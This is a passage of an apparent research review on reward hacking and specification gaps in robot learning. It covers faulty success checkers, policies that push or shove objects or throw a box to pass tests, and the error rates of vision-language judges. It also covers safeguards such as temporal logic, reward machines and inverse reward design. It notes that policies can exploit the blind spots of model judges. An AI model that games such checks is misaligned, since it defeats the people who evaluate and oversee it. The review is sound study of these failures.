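The experiment used two simulated tasks for a pair of arms, passing a cube from one to the other and inserting a peg. A scripted controller did the tasks while Bedi varied the objects' positions, angles and friction, so some attempts failed. A crude check based only on the arms' joints marked attempts as successful, and the simulator's record of the objects gave the true outcome. Bedi kept 500 attempts per task that the check had marked as successful. Of these, 238 cube attempts and 159 peg attempts had failed. These proportions depend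 on the deliberately simple check and the chosen disturbances, so they don't measure how common such errors are in real datasets.

Classifiers then tried to separate the real successes from the false ones. One used joint velocities and the other used the object's position and size in the final camera image:

| Task | False successes found from joint data | False successes found from the image |
|---|---|---|
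| Passing the cube | 97% | 99% |
| Inserting the peg | 65% | 94% |

For the peg, the joint-data classifier also rejected about 19 per cent of the real successes. If these rates held for all 500 peg attempts, filtering by joint data would reduce the share of failures in the training set from 32 to about 17 per cent, and filtering by image would reduce it to about 3 per cent.

Bedi warns that the joint-data results are an optimistic upper limit. In the cube task, the groups differed in average velocity by as little as one part in a thousand, a difference that a noiseless simulator can measure but sensor noise on a real robot would hide. The peg result also depends on a controller that was given the peg's true position and adjusted the arm to it. The image classifier's task was easy too, because it could find the object by its colour. Both classifiers were trained on correct labels, so this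 way of cleaning a dataset needs a reliable success test for at least some of the attempts.

### Training on a faulty checker

SimAudit shows that released policies reach states where the checker is wrong. Song and colleagues didn't train any policies, so the paper doesn't show that training on the checker's output makes policies reach those states more often.

Under the formula that Luo and colleagues used to explain their drawer results, training on a yes-or-no checker should multiply the probabilities of phantom and real successes by the same factor, because the checker gives both the same score. On RoboTwin, 10.2 per cent of π0.5's recorded successes were phantom, or 4.7 per cent of all its attempts. If training on that checker raised the recorded success rate from 46.2 to 90 per cent, phantom successes would roughly double to 9.2 per cent of attempts, while real ones would rise from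 41.5 to 80.8 per cent. In practice the proportions can shift, because one behaviour may be easier to learn than the other.

The most direct evidence comes from RoboTwin's task of moving a can next to a pot. *SimpleVLA-RL* reported that a policy learned to push the can, but the instruction in RLinf's list is to "pick up the can". The checker tests only where the can and the pot end up, so it can count a push as a success even if the policy never picks up the can.

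Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, found another way to pass the same test: the arm shoves the pot towards the can. They counted a shove when an attempt passed and the pot had moved at least 10 cm. They trained policies with three methods, five runs each, and tried policies from each method on a real robot:

| Training method | Shoves in simulation, lowest to highest run | Shoves in 25 real trials | Proper successes in 25 real trials |
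|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | 0.7–7.0% | 1 | 4 |
| RL-ZVP | 0.6–20.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Prism-GRPO | 0.6–1.3% | 0 | 6 |

RL-ZVP also learns from groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail, using the randomness of the policy's actions. Prism-GRPO instead adds up to 0.2 points for avoiding hard contact with objects other than the target. Every success still scores higher than any failure, but gentler successes score higher than violent ones.

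All three methods used the same faulty checker, yet the rate of shoving varied tenfold between runs that used only the success reward. A defect in a checker therefore doesn't determine how often a policy will exploit it. The real trials are too few to distinguish Prism-GRPO from the plain success reward. The study has no group trained on a corrected checker, so it can't show how much of the shoving the faulty checker caused.

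Deng and colleagues trace the shove to a mistake that the checker happened to count as a success. When the can was on the left, the policy sometimes repeated a movement it had learned for picking up a can on the right, and the arm hit the pot in between. In simulation, the pot could slide unrealistically far, which was enough to meet the success condition.

The drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues compared training on a faulty success test, a video model, with training on the simulator's own test of the true outcome. In one version, which followed the video model's published training recipe, the episode ended when the model's estimated probability of success exceeded 0.6. On a separate set of attempts, this test accepted 73 per cent of real successes and 89 per cent of wrong-drawer failures, in which the robot opened only the wrong drawer. Training with the recipe raised wrong-drawer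 failures by 11.1 percentage points and successes by 5.7. Training on the simulator's test produced no clear rise in wrong-drawer failures.

The simulator's test checks only the requested drawer, so it also misses any change to the other one. After training on this test, the robot opened the other drawer further in a larger share of attempts, an increase of 5.0 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.6 to 9.6). In most of these extra cases, it had opened both drawers. With a different starting policy and a graded version of the same test, there was no clear change. This is at most weak evidence that training on an incomplete test increases the side effects the test doesn't measure.

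A policy must also trigger a checker's error before training can reinforce the behavior that exploits it. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, models that had seen no demonstrations of five RoboTwin tasks started with no successes and still had none after reinforcement learning. One of the five was the can task, where the checker would have accepted a push.

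## Whether high scores match intended behaviour

A success checker can be right about every attempt and still accept unwanted behaviour, because it usually tests where things end up and not how they got there. Finding such behaviour requires watching the robot. Several studies from 2026 have done this, some with human raters and some with *vision-language models*, which take both images and text as input. Their ratings often differ from the scores, although sometimes the rater is wrong.

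### Delivering a package by throwing it

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated humanoid instructed to walk to a large box, stand behind it, and push it to a target while maintaining contact. The success condition requires only that the box be within 10 cm of the target horizontally, at any height or speed. Meeting it ends the episode, so a box flying over the target would pass. When trained with a reward from Eureka's search, which gets no visual feedback on the robot, the humanoid threw the box.

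The paper's own system, RDA, searches for rewards using the judgment of a vision-language model, GPT-5, instead of the benchmark score. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks (seven for the package task) and writes rewards with terms for them. After the simulated robot trains on a reward, GPT-5 examines 20 images from an attempt and the values of the reward terms, then scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score and uses GPT-5's comments to guide the next revision.

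Within two rounds, RDA's humanoid delivered the box every time, but it did so by leaning its torso against the box. GPT-5 gave a score of 0.5 to the subtask about placing both hands on the box and rewrote it to require continuous contact with both hands. It also multiplied the reward for moving the box forward by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so pushing with the torso alone gave almost no reward. The policy's *alignment*, a rating from 0 to 1 of how well its videos match the instruction, rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the search. Eureka's policy reached 0.28, and the policy trained with the reference reward reached 0.08.

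On 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill, RDA and Eureka were close. RDA had an alignment of 0.95 and a success rate of 0.90, and Eureka had 0.87 for both. On four humanoid tasks, RDA's alignment was 0.70 and Eureka's was 0.47, but RDA's success rate of 0.42 was slightly lower than Eureka's.

Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1, not people, to rate alignment. To reduce bias, they chose a different model from the one that guides the search, but the two models may share blind spots that a policy could exploit to get good ratings from both. The success rates are firmer evidence because the benchmarks' own code produces them. In a test on the package task and a charger-plugging task, adding the video analysis raised success from 0.55 to 0.83 and alignment from 0.35 to 0.82.

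### Six methods on equal terms

Papers on reward-writing systems use different language models, learning algorithms and budgets, so their results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* rebuilds 14 published methods in one program, called BIRD, which represents each method as a list of settings. It then compares six of them: Eureka, RF-Agent, REvolve, R\*, CARD and RDA. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, and all six methods used the same learning algorithm within each benchmark. Each search trained 40 policies, except CARD's, which trained four.

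The 21 tasks came from four benchmarks. Ten were Meta-World tasks for a single robot arm, five were standard movement tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, four were Assistax tasks in which a robot arm assists a patient, and two were walking and crawling in HumanoidBench. REvolve, which evolves several separate groups of rewards, did best overall, losing only to RDA on HumanoidBench. No other method consistently beat the rest. CARD did worse, but by less than would be expected with a tenth of the budget.

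The researchers also switched on 30 design choices in up to three of the methods, on nine tasks with five runs each. Most made no clear difference, including many of the researchers' own ideas. Four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that scored highest on its own reward during training, instead of the last version
- summarising the feedback to the language model
- grading candidates by task success
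- showing the language model the last four turns of the conversation

With 30 choices and 95 per cent intervals, we should expect about one useless choice to look helpful by chance.

The researchers then built a recipe, starting from RDA and trying 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks. The final configuration, ERA-U, beat RDA by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 without using the benchmark score during the search. A variant, ERA-S, changes one setting to rank the candidates by the benchmark's own reward or success signal. Across all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second. Picking the best of 24 configurations would exaggerate the gain on the tasks used for picking, but the two recipes also ranked first and second when the researchers left out every task used in development.

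The cause of ERA-U's advantage is less clear. The configuration it builds on was only 0.01 ahead of RDA. ERA-U added the rule about keeping the best version of the policy, but it also trained for 40 million steps per search instead of 13.5 million.

### Better policies without a more similar reward

One might expect repeated revision to bring a written reward gradually closer to the benchmark's reference reward. To test this, the researchers measured the *EPIC distance* between the two. This method first removes any difference that potential-based shaping could explain, then computes the correlation ρ between the rewards over a sample of moves:

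$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they agree perfectly, about 0.7 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are opposites. On the ten Meta-World tasks, rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD were about 0.2 from the reference reward, equivalent to a correlation of 0.92. Rewards from a fourth method, designed for the racing game Gran Turismo, were about 0.3 away, and random rewards were 0.65 away.

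Over five rounds of revision, these distances fell significantly in only one of the 40 combinations of method and task, and rose significantly in ten. On four MuJoCo tasks, the rewards from Eureka and RDA moved further from the reference reward, those from the Gran Turismo method stayed about as far away, and only CARD's moved closer. A reward's distance also barely predicted how well the policy trained on it scored, with rank correlations of −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on MuJoCo.

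So the search finds rewards that train better policies without recovering the reference reward. This fits Singh's result with the thirst penalty, but it doesn't show that the rewards were moving away from what people want, because the reference reward is also a shaped reward with faults. The measurement also used only moves from competent policies. Two rewards could match closely on those moves and still differ on flailing or throwing, the kinds of behaviour in which reward hacking would occur.

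### What two people saw

Two of the study's authors rated 257 clips of trained policies from 22 tasks on five-point scales. *Completion* is whether the robot achieved the task, and *naturalness* is whether it did so the way the rater expected. The raters didn't know which method had produced a clip, but they did know what the study was for. This table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

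| Benchmark | Clips | Mean benchmark score | Mean completion rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

Human ratings agree only weakly with the scores on both Assistax and HumanoidBench, but for opposite reasons. On Assistax, the ratings were more generous than the scores because the arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, and from the camera's distance people often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching its target. On HumanoidBench, the ratings were harsher because the score rewarded upright, forward-moving behaviour that people didn't consider walking or crawling. The correlation there is also low partly because nearly all the ratings were at the bottom of the scale, which left little variation to correlate.

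Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Training sometimes finds strange policies by accident, so the researchers also wrote two control scripts by hand. One made the humanoid hop while facing backwards and the other made it rock in place, and both earned a reference reward comparable to the trained policies'. The problem is therefore in the reward, which multiplies terms for posture, speed close to 1 metre per second and low effort, none of which requires ordinary steps.

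The most worrying case was an Assistax policy for scratching a patient's itch. It scored well on the reference reward, yet at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kN, about the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. Simulators can exaggerate the peak force of a sudden contact, so a real robot might not have pressed quite so hard. The policy did poorly on a separate Assistax reward meant to represent human preferences, which would have warned a designer who checked it.

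Across the whole sample, only 11 of the 75 clips with high completion ratings (15 per cent) had low naturalness ratings. But no method was consistently both successful and natural on Assistax and HumanoidBench, including ERA-U and RDA, which use vision-language judges. This qualifies Lee's result on the package task, where the instruction described the intended manner in some detail and a model did the rating.

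*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* acknowledges that the two authors who rated the clips may not represent people in general. Their ratings agreed less on naturalness (rank correlation 0.54 over 17 clips both rated) than on completion (0.83 over 24). These samples are too small for precise estimates, but the hopping and rocking scripts are enough to show that the reward is faulty.

### Gaits specified only in words

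Some tasks specify how the robot should move. Sadikoglu and colleagues built ROOT, a system that writes rewards for gaits the user describes in words. A trot, for example, is "a two-beat diagonal pattern" in which opposite front and hind legs move together. In a pace, the legs on the same side move together, and a canter has three beats. The seven tasks are a trot, a pace and a canter on a simulated Unitree Go2 robot dog, a crab crawl and a spider creep on the four-legged Ant, and plain running or hopping on two simpler robots.

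ROOT stores every experiment in a tree, along with the reward code, the trained policy, a description of the policy's videos and the lessons learned. One language-model role proposes which earlier reward to revise and how, a second criticises the proposal, and a third decides. Gemini 3.1 Pro analyses videos of the trained robot from several angles and describes what is still wrong. The search can return to an older branch when a revision makes things worse.

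Sadikoglu and colleagues compared ROOT with Eureka, Text2Reward, Language to Rewards, CARD and LAPP, a method that learns from a language model's preferences between attempts. Three other vision-language models rated posture and leg coordination from 1 to 5, and the average is the alignment score. A separate accuracy measure, computed from the simulator's state, tested the gait itself:

| Gait | ROOT: alignment | ROOT: accuracy (%) | Highest accuracy among the others (%) | Alignment of that method |
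|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 4.67 | 86.8 | 79.6 (Eureka) | 4.67 |
| Pace | 4.50 | 78.4 | 77.5 (Text2Reward) | 4.39 |
| Canter | 3.61 | 70.5 | 70.8 (LAPP) | 3.22 |
| Crab crawl | 4.44 | 47.7 | 65.2 (Text2Reward) | 2.72 |
| Spider creep | 3.89 | 35.5 | 54.4 (LAPP) | 3.89 |

ROOT's alignment score averaged 4.14 across all seven tasks, against 3.56 for the next best method, Language to Rewards. But the trot produced by Language to Rewards was rated 4.61 out of 5 despite a measured accuracy of 9.8 per cent, and LAPP's trot was rated 3.94 with an accuracy of zero. The paper concludes that such ratings can't establish correct coordination on their own.

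A low accuracy figure for the trot or the pace doesn't necessarily mean that the gait was wrong. Accuracy is the product of four scores, for staying up, keeping to the commanded speed, placing the feet in the right pattern and moving smoothly. A policy with 0.9 on all four gets 66 per cent. If its speed score alone falls to 0.1, it gets 7 per cent, although its legs still move in the correct pairs.

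The measure for the crab crawl also contains an unstated requirement, like those Song's audit found in success checkers. The description asks the Ant to crawl sideways with coordinated legs and its body low, but the measure also requires the two legs on each side to move together. A policy that crawled sideways in some other rhythm would follow the description and still get a low accuracy score. This may be one reason people preferred ROOT's crab crawl even though Text2Reward's scored higher on accuracy.

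Those people compared pairs of videos for the crab crawl, the spider creep and the canter, and chose ROOT in 51 to 63 per cent of cases, excluding ties. If 40 of 100 judgments were ties, for instance, 63 per cent would mean that 38 favoured ROOT and 22 favoured the other method. The percentages also pool all the other methods, some of which had barely learned the gait; Eureka's canter, for example, had an accuracy of 0.8 per cent. Since some of the other methods were so weak, 51 per cent is close to no preference, and even 63 per cent is modest.

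ROOT's memory of past experiments seems to matter a great deal. Removing it lowered the mean accuracy on those three gaits from 51 to 11 per cent, and removing the video critic as well lowered it to 2 per cent. Sadikoglu and colleagues didn't test a version with the memory but without the critic, so the critic's contribution to the final result is unknown. Each set of repeated measurements also comes from a single chosen policy, so the measurements don't show how much the results would vary between runs of the search.

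### How often a vision-language judge is wrong

RDA, ERA-U and ROOT all depend on a model's ability to tell from images what a robot did. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested the simplest version of that ability, deciding whether an attempt succeeded. It gave 13 models the instructions and images from 2,197 attempts. These came from 14 public sources, 12 of them recorded on real robots. About three-quarters of the failures occurred naturally, whereas most earlier tests used staged or edited failures.

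The measure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes a judge recognises and the share of failures it recognises. Guessing gives 0.5. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77, and an open model, Gemma 4, reached 0.75. Judges did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but badly when it depended on contact. No judge exceeded 0.60 on a set of precise assembly tasks, such as inserting parts into a board.

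The five models trained specifically to detect robot failures all did worse than the general models they were built from. One of them, RoboReward-8B, also missed many wrong-drawer failures in Luo's experiments. Another, RoboFAC-7B, correctly labelled all 30 failed attempts from its own source, but it also labelled 28 of the 30 successful ones as failures. Its published accuracy was 80.6 per cent, but a program that always answered "failure" would have scored nearly as well, because 79.7 per cent of the attempts in the published test were failures.

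Navasardyan and colleagues also read Gemma 4's written reasoning. It often mentioned a doubtful detail but still concluded that the task had succeeded. In one case it described an apple in a bowl that was visibly empty. In another, grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera but were clearly on the table from two others, and the model's answer relied on the first view. They read these examples without a fixed protocol, so they can't say how common each error is. More reasoning didn't seem to help, since the model's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones.

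Cropping the images to the part of the scene that decides the outcome raised the best judge's balanced accuracy by about 2 points. A majority vote of the three best judges gained about as much at roughly three times the cost, but its balanced accuracy on assembly was still only 0.55.

What an accuracy of 0.77 does to a reward search depends on the kind of error. Suppose a judge is right about 77 per cent of successes and 77 per cent of failures. A policy with a true success rate of $p$ then gets a reported rate of

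$$0.77p + 0.23(1-p) = 0.23 + 0.54p$$

A policy that succeeds 20 per cent of the time appears to succeed about 34 per cent, and more than half of its reported successes are false. But a better policy still gets a higher reported success rate, so with enough attempts the search would choose the right reward. The danger comes from errors that favour a particular behaviour, as with the wrong drawer in Luo's experiments.

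*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found a related weakness in its judge when it compared the judge's completion ratings with the benchmark scores. Human raters differed from the benchmark score by about 0.23 at every score level. The judge was about as close on low-scoring policies, but its difference rose to about 0.42 on high-scoring ones. The benchmark score is not always right, as the hopping humanoid shows, but the human raters stayed closer to it than the judge did on the high-scoring policies. If the pattern holds, a search guided by the judge gets a weaker signal once its policies become good.

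### What a camera cannot show

Some of these errors would remain however good the model became, because the images don't contain the information needed to avoid them. A simulated arm usually doesn't deform, so a tool pressing on it with 3 newtons can look the same as one pressing with 3,000. A gap of a few millimetres between a gripper and a part may be invisible from across the room. Speed is hard to judge from a few still frames, and the gripper often hides the object it is holding.

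A designer can also give the judge the forces, positions and speeds that the camera misses, because the simulator stores them. ROOT's final raters received the simulator's record of falls, and ERA-U's judge received the robot's state along with the frames. RDA's judge receives the values of the reward terms, but a term's code may not measure what its name suggests. The "hand contact" term in the package task, for example, is calculated from the distance between each hand and the back of the box, so a palm hovering just behind the box would score almost as well as one pressing on it.

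On a real robot, someone has to install a sensor to get the same information. Four sources in *FailBench* include recordings of force or sound, but the judges received only images and the instruction, so the study can't show how much those recordings would help. The study also covers only arms with simple grippers on tabletops. Its results don't show how well a model would judge a humanoid's walk, or whether it could recognise an unnatural success.

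### Whether an odd success is an error

Researchers disagree about what to call a policy that reaches the goal in a way nobody expected. SimpleVLA-RL presents the arm that pushed its can as having discovered a better strategy. One can defend that view more generally by arguing that the task description did not specify how to reach the goal, and that a designer who wanted a particular style could have asked for it. A robot's body also differs from a person's, so its best way of moving may look strange to us. In the rating study, "naturalness" means only that the behaviour matched a rater's expectations, and the two raters' expectations differed.

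The opposite view is that people rely on many expectations they don't write down. For example, someone who asks a robot to scratch an itch doesn't add that it shouldn't crush their arm. People can also agree almost unanimously that behaviour is unnatural even when no description ruled it out. On HumanoidBench, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. That figure overstates the agreement about odd successes, because many of those humanoids were also failing by the benchmark's own measure, so the nine high-scoring policies are better evidence.

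Much of the disagreement disappears once we check what the description already requires. Hopping backwards is not walking, and the raters' mean completion rating on HumanoidBench was 0.10, so they mostly saw a failure to walk rather than a walk in poor style. In this case the description was adequate and the score was wrong. The thrown package is similar, because the instruction said to maintain contact. The scratching arm did satisfy the wording of its description, but the harm makes its behaviour an error by any reasonable standard, and the missing requirement was a limit on force rather than a matter of taste.

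Some descriptions do leave open how the task should be done, as with the pushed can. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests, but doesn't test, that the gap between score and naturalness will widen as reward-writing systems improve, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. Its ratings show how hard it would be to include naturalness for manipulation tasks, where raters were highly confident in only 60 per cent of their naturalness ratings on Meta-World and 47 per cent on Assistax. A reward trained on such ratings would partly reflect one person's habits.

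A model can also add requirements that the user never had. Lee and colleagues give the package instruction in two versions. The longer one requires the humanoid to put both hands on the box, but the shorter one requires only contact, which a torso provides. If a user had written the shorter version, GPT-5 would have added the two-hand requirement itself, and the search would have used its later rounds to correct a policy that already followed the instruction.

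## Trials of safeguards against specification gaps

Researchers have tried to close specification gaps by writing tasks in a formal language, by treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer meant, by testing rewards before relying on them, and by limiting how far training optimizes them. Most of these safeguards help with the gap they address. But researchers rarely asked people whether the result was what they had meant, and several of the trials involved no robot.

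### One instruction in temporal logic

*Temporal logic* is ordinary logic with added operators for time. It suits the instruction "put the cup on the shelf and leave it there" well, because "leave it there" is about time. Let $s$ mean that the cup is on the shelf, and let $p$ mean that the cup is on the shelf and the gripper isn't touching it. The operator $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some step from now on", and $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step from now on".

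| Formula | Meaning | An attempt it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{F}\,s$ | The cup is on the shelf at some step | The cup lands on the shelf and falls off |
| $\mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{G}\,s$ | From some step on, the cup stays on the shelf | The gripper never lets go |
| $\mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{G}\,p$ | From some step on, the cup stays there untouched | The arm takes the cup down once and puts it back |
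| $\mathbf{G}_{[8,10]}\,p$ | The cup is there, untouched, from second 8 to second 10 | The same |

Simulated episodes are finite, so the third formula is true whenever $p$ holds at the last step. A cup that is still toppling when time runs out could therefore pass, even though this formula looks closest to the instruction. The fourth formula uses *signal temporal logic*, which attaches times to the operators. It requires the cup to rest untouched for the last two seconds of a ten-second episode.

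To choose among these formulas, the designer has to decide whether the robot must let go and how long the cup must stay. Other ambiguities also get a fixed answer, though perhaps not one that anyone chose deliberately. The symbol $s$ stands for a piece of code, and if that code checks only contact and horizontal distance, like the RoboCasa365 functions in Song's audit, an upside-down cup passes every formula in the table. The designer could also add $\mathbf{G}(s \rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,s)$, which forbids taking the cup down again. But this would fail a robot that lifts a badly placed cup to set it down more safely, even though many people would welcome that.

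The household benchmark BEHAVIOR defines its goals with predicates such as "on top of" and "inside". Such goals are easy to reuse across scenes, but each describes a single state, so they can express only the first half of the cup instruction.

### Whether people can check a formula

Writing a specification as a formula guards against errors only if someone notices when the formula is wrong. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can do this, with 62 participants, some of them familiar with formal methods. Each saw 30 specifications for a grid-based game of capture the flag and judged whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. On average they were right 45 per cent of the time. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

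The participants tended to accept specifications as valid, so they judged valid ones more accurately than faulty ones. Their confidence was almost the same whether they were right or wrong. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but rewriting the formulas as indented English or as decision trees made no significant difference. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called such specifications interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people.

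The task was harder than reading one line about a cup, because participants had to consider every plan a formula allowed, but a designer who approves a formula has to do the same. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of misconceptions about temporal logic, warns that there is no safeguard after approval, because the software applies a misunderstood formula exactly as written. The problem remains when a language model writes the formula if the person approving it can't reliably spot a mistake.

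### Reward machines

A formula can be used to judge whether a run succeeded, but it gives little guidance for learning. A *reward machine* is a small diagram of states and arrows that gives rewards as the task progresses. At each step, a labelling function lists which propositions are true, such as "the drawer is open", and the machine follows the matching arrow and gives the reward attached to it. The policy observes the machine's current state, so it doesn't need memory to track what it has already done. For the cube's two-second hold, a machine could count the steps with 100 waiting states, one for each step, and return to the start if the cup or cube moves.

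Language models can now build reward machines. *ARM-FM* (2025) turns a task description into a machine that rewards sub-goals such as collecting a key. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) had a language model write machines for 12 tasks, ten times each. Of the 120 machines, 114 were equivalent to an expert's and the other six were malformed. The instructions, such as "Go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle", were already close to logic. The trial therefore shows that the model translates such instructions well, but not how it handles an instruction that leaves something out.

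The harder part is the labelling function. In their system, a vision-language model looks at images and decides which propositions are true. On four tasks for a simulated robot arm, they compared this with asking the same model whether the whole task was done:

| Task | Success (%): model judges whole task | Machine, labels taken as correct | Machine, allowing for label errors | Machine, true labels |
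|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 73 | 59 | 98 | 98 |
| Close both and lock them | 9 | 16 | 53 | 97 |
| Put cube in drawer | 2 | 84 | 87 | 86 |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 0 | 53 | 73 | 72 |

The system allows for errors by keeping a probability for each state of the machine. It also discounts labels that are physically impossible, such as a locked drawer opening. These measures were enough except on the locking task, where the model often failed to recognise a closed drawer or window.

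The machine largely removes mistakes about the order of steps, which leaves recognition as the main source of error. The designer needs some correctly labelled attempts to estimate how often the labels are wrong. Even a correct label can mislead if its definition is poor. If the simulator counts a drawer as open at 5 cm, a perfect machine will reward opening it 5 cm. The policies in this experiment learned from machines written by experts, not from the generated ones, so the experiment did not test the whole process from written description to robot behaviour.

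### Compiling an instruction into a test

*RoboPlayground* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that hides the formal specification from users, who describe a task with blocks in ordinary words. A language model fills in a fixed form with the objects, starting positions and goal, then writes the code, including the success condition. Before accepting a task, the system puts the blocks in the goal position and runs the physics for 50 steps without moving the robot. The success condition must then be true, and no block may drift more than 1 cm over another 50 steps.

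In the user study, 26 people each built the same task with three tools:

| Tool | Usability (0–100, higher is better) | Mental workload (0–100, lower is better) | Preferred by (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboPlayground | 83.4 | 18.6 | 69 |
| Cursor, an AI code editor | 68.8 | 36.7 | 23 |
| GenSim, an earlier task generator | 52.5 | 41.8 | 8 |

These figures show that the tool is easy to use, but not whether the success condition matched what each person had in mind. An easy tool could even make people less likely to check this.

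In a separate test on about 26 generated tasks, only 12 per cent ran and met their own success condition without validation, while all of them did with every check on. A language model's rating of how well the success condition matched the instruction rose only from 71.1 to 73.6 out of 100. The small rise makes sense because placing the blocks in the goal position confirms only that the goal is possible, and doesn't test whether the user asked for it. When a check fails, the automatic repair may also relax a geometric constraint or rewrite part of the success condition, which could take the task further from the request.

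The system also relies on choices that its users never see. For tasks with lettered blocks, a letter counts as readable if its face is within about 14 degrees of the viewing direction and the letter is within about 20 degrees of upright. Wang and colleagues tuned these limits by trial and error. The limits are reasonable, but a user who asks for a row of letters in alphabetical order has not agreed to them.

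### Treating the reward as evidence

All of these methods try to write the task down correctly. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead assumes that the designer will make mistakes. The robot treats the written reward as evidence about the true one and interprets it in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

The method first models the designer. If the true reward is $r^*$, the chance of writing the reward $\tilde r$ is

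$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto e^{\beta V}$$

where $V$ is the true reward that a robot would earn in the *training* environment by following $\tilde r$, and $\beta$ measures how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then turns this around and gives a probability for each possible true reward. Finally, the robot plans cautiously, choosing the behaviour whose worst outcome under the plausible rewards is best.

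In a small example, a delivery robot loses 1 point per step. On the training map it can take 10 steps, five of them across grass, or 14 steps on dirt. Grass is either harmless or makes the robot lose 2 extra points per step, and the robot initially assigns these possibilities equal probability. The true reward for the short route is therefore −10 or −20, and for the long route it is −14. The designer could have written a reward that sends the robot across the grass, but wrote one that sends it around. With $\beta = 0.5$, a designer would choose the reward for the long route about 12 per cent of the time if grass were harmless and 95 per cent of the time if it were harmful. The robot therefore assigns a probability of about 89 per cent to grass being harmful.

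The training map contained no wet concrete, so a designer who cared about concrete and one who didn't would have written the same reward. The robot therefore learns nothing about it and keeps both possibilities at 50 per cent. Now it meets a new map where the short route crosses concrete:

| Route | If concrete is harmless | If crossing it costs 6 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the concrete | −10 | −16 | −13 | −16 |
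| Round it | −14 | −14 | −14 | −14 |

The robot crosses the concrete if it follows the written reward literally, or if it is uncertain about the reward and maximises the average over the possible rewards. Uncertainty makes it go round only when it also plans for the worst case.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps where the training map had dirt and grass and the test map also had lava. Their robot entered the lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. It also did so when it had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw measurements for each square. Avoiding lava was much harder when a classifier had first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because lava then often looked like something familiar. The researchers generated the written rewards themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether real designers make the kind of mistakes the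 formula assumes.

Caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. The inference requires finding the best behaviour for each of many candidate rewards, which is quick on a small grid but would take a training run per candidate for a simulated arm. The method also can't help if none of the candidates resembles the true reward.

A more basic limit of inverse reward design is its assumption that the written reward works well in training. If a policy already exploits the reward there, as with the cube that dips on every hundredth step, the method would treat the dipping as evidence of what the designer wanted. Inverse reward design addresses the gap that appears in new scenes, but most of the cases in robot simulators arose during training.

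Later work has kept the inference but changed its inputs. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the true reward may not be among those a designer is able to write, so a simple written reward can be evidence for a complicated true reward. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) considers several ways to plan cautiously, such as comparing each state with a baseline. In the divide-and-conquer study, real people wrote the rewards, one map at a time.

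*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* also starts from the reward a person wrote, but corrects it using preferences between behaviours. The method assumes the written reward is either right or too generous. When the researchers tested it in a pandemic simulator where this assumption did not hold, it still worked and needed less data than learning a reward from scratch. Unlike inverse reward design, the method can correct a fault that shows up in training, provided someone compares the relevant behaviours.

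### Testing rewards during training

When a language model has written several rewards, the designer has to pick one. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *RHYVE* that the best choice can change as the policy improves. Their method pauses training at a few checkpoints, briefly trains a copy of the policy on each candidate reward, and compares the copies on one success measure. If the same reward keeps winning, training uses it throughout. If one reward wins early and another reliably wins later, training switches from the first to the second. If the results are unclear, it doesn't switch.

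The main test used three hand-made rewards for a simulated arm that opens a cabinet. Early comparisons were unreliable, because a policy that hasn't reached the handle can't show which reward is better at opening the door. Each row averages eight runs:

| Training | Best success score | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Task-focused reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| The same, with extra training equal to the cost of the comparisons | 0.339 | 0.019 |
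| Guiding reward first, then the task-focused one | 0.389 | 0.163 |

Extra training explains most of the gain in the best score but none of the gain in the final score. The scores are low in every row, and Wu and colleagues caution that the best scores vary widely between runs.

With rewards written by a language model, an early switch raised the best score from 0.211 to 0.639 for one set of candidates, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 for another. The paper gives two different results, 0.298 and 0.125, for the second set when the researchers chose the schedule on some runs and tested it on others. Every method failed on a cube-stacking task, so the methods could not be compared there. The method requires one short training run for each candidate at each checkpoint, or 15 for three rewards and five checkpoints.

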